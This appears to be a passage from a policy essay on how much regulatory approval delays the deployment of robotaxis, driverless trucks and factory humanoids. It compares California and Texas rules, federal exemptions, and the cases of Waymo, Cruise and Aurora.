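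The DMV barred Waymo only from the roads where its cars had failed, a narrower penalty than it had given Cruise. In 2023 it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information, and the business did not recover. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced further enforcement tools and wider reporting duties in 2026, and SB 1246 will add quarterly records of stranded vehicles from 2028. With better data and narrower penalties, a regulator can step in earlier without shutting a company down.

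### How much delay regulators cause

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated self-sufficient AI with Ajeya Cotra, counts regulatory approval among the causes of slow growth. Cotra expects regulation and other barriers to delay automation inside the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. The waits described above are roughly in line with her estimate. Waymo's passenger plan took less than nine months and Nuro's exemption took 16, while General Motors gave up after 29. But a company that needs several approvals may have to get them one after another, and two 16-month waits would take more than two years.

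Robotaxis may also exaggerate the delay Cotra should expect, because she has different machines in mind. A robot that replaces chips inside a company's own data centre needs fewer permissions than a taxi on a public road. Power stations and mines are a harder case for her, since they often need environmental permits and permission to connect to the grid, whether people or robots run them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly wherever safety is critical. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations can adopt a new technology only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, and that organisations are more cautious when mistakes have serious consequences. Regulation is only one reason for the slow pace. Cruise's national pause supports their view, because California's order did not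 apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida. The company may have wanted to protect passengers, avoid lawsuits or keep other states from issuing their own bans, and its decision alone does not show which.

Waymo's growth is some evidence against the prediction of slow diffusion. Its fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to between 4,000 and 4,500 by the end of the year, despite several recalls and investigations. That is fast for a company that has to buy, equip and maintain every vehicle, although a few thousand taxis are still a tiny share of American cars.

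Markey's complaint about weak oversight is compatible with Lee's about slow approval, since they concern different stages. An agency can take years to decide on an exemption and also fail to notice that a recall has not worked. If the same small group of engineers handles both jobs, speeding up exemptions may slow investigations. NHTSA's promise to decide within months is therefore more welcome if it also has enough staff to monitor the extra vehicles on the road.

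### Comparing states and factories

Comparing places with different rules is a better way to separate regulation from other causes, and driverless trucks offer the cleanest comparison. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 and required no state permit for them until 2026, while California prohibited driverless heavy trucks. Aurora began regular driverless freight trips in Texas in the spring of 2025. Texas law had allowed such trips for almost eight years by then, but no company had offered them because the trucks were not ready, which a faster regulator could not have changed.

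California's prohibition on driverless trucks could delay Aurora only once the company had a working truck. The DMV published draft rules for driverless trucks in April 2025, closed a last round of comments that December and authorised the trucks in 2026. So the prohibition may have delayed a company like Aurora by about a year in California. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes the absence of driverless trucks partly to opposition from organised labour, so the delay was at least partly a political choice, and more examiners would not have removed it.

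A private company can also insist on an operator. Within weeks of Aurora's launch, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although it did not think its system needed an operator and Texas law did not require one.

Permissive state rules seem less important for robotaxis. California has some of the strictest rules in the country, yet Waymo runs more than 1,000 of its cars in Los Angeles alone. Companies seem willing to go through a demanding permit process to reach large, rich cities with mild weather. The Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a Californian permit to test with a driver and six that could test without one, but only Waymo had a permit to deploy. If permits were the main obstacle, many of the others should be carrying passengers without drivers in Texas, where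 the rules were looser, but only a few companies do. Tesla opened Cybercab service in two Texan cities first, which is consistent with lenient rules attracting new services, but it also builds the car near Austin.

Comparisons between states can also underestimate regulators' effect on deployment. Federal rules, including the cap on exempted vehicles, apply in every state, so these comparisons can't measure their effect. A company also runs much the same software everywhere, so one state's order can change its service in another. After California's ban, passengers in Austin lost freeway trips too, so a simple comparison of Austin with Los Angeles would show no effect from the ban.

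American factories can deploy robots with hardly any prior approval, yet humanoids have not spread quickly there, which suggests that approval is not the main constraint. Only about 7,500 of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work. BMW's logistics chief says they are still slower than people, and hiring more examiners at regulators would not change that.

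A lack of rules can also slow factories' adoption of robots, even when no law requires an approval. A careful buyer may wait for the unfinished safety standard for robots that have to keep their balance, and an insurer may charge more for a machine that nobody knows how to assess. Both problems come from a lack of test methods, which regulatory capacity includes.

The factory comparison shows that removing approval requirements is not enough to make robots spread. It cannot show how many more robotaxis there would be without permits, because robotaxis can already do paid work that most humanoids cannot. Regulation matters more as the technology improves, since permit requirements delay deployment only once a machine is ready to deploy. If humanoids became reliable enough to work among the public, the shortage of tests and examiners, which hardly matters in a fenced factory, could begin to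 slow their deployment.

To measure the delay directly, researchers would need to know when the company's own safety team judged each new service ready and when the last authority gave permission. They would also have to count the applications that authorities rightly refused and the services that had to stop soon after launch. Waymo's freeway service would be difficult to classify because the company wrongly judged it ready in June 2026.
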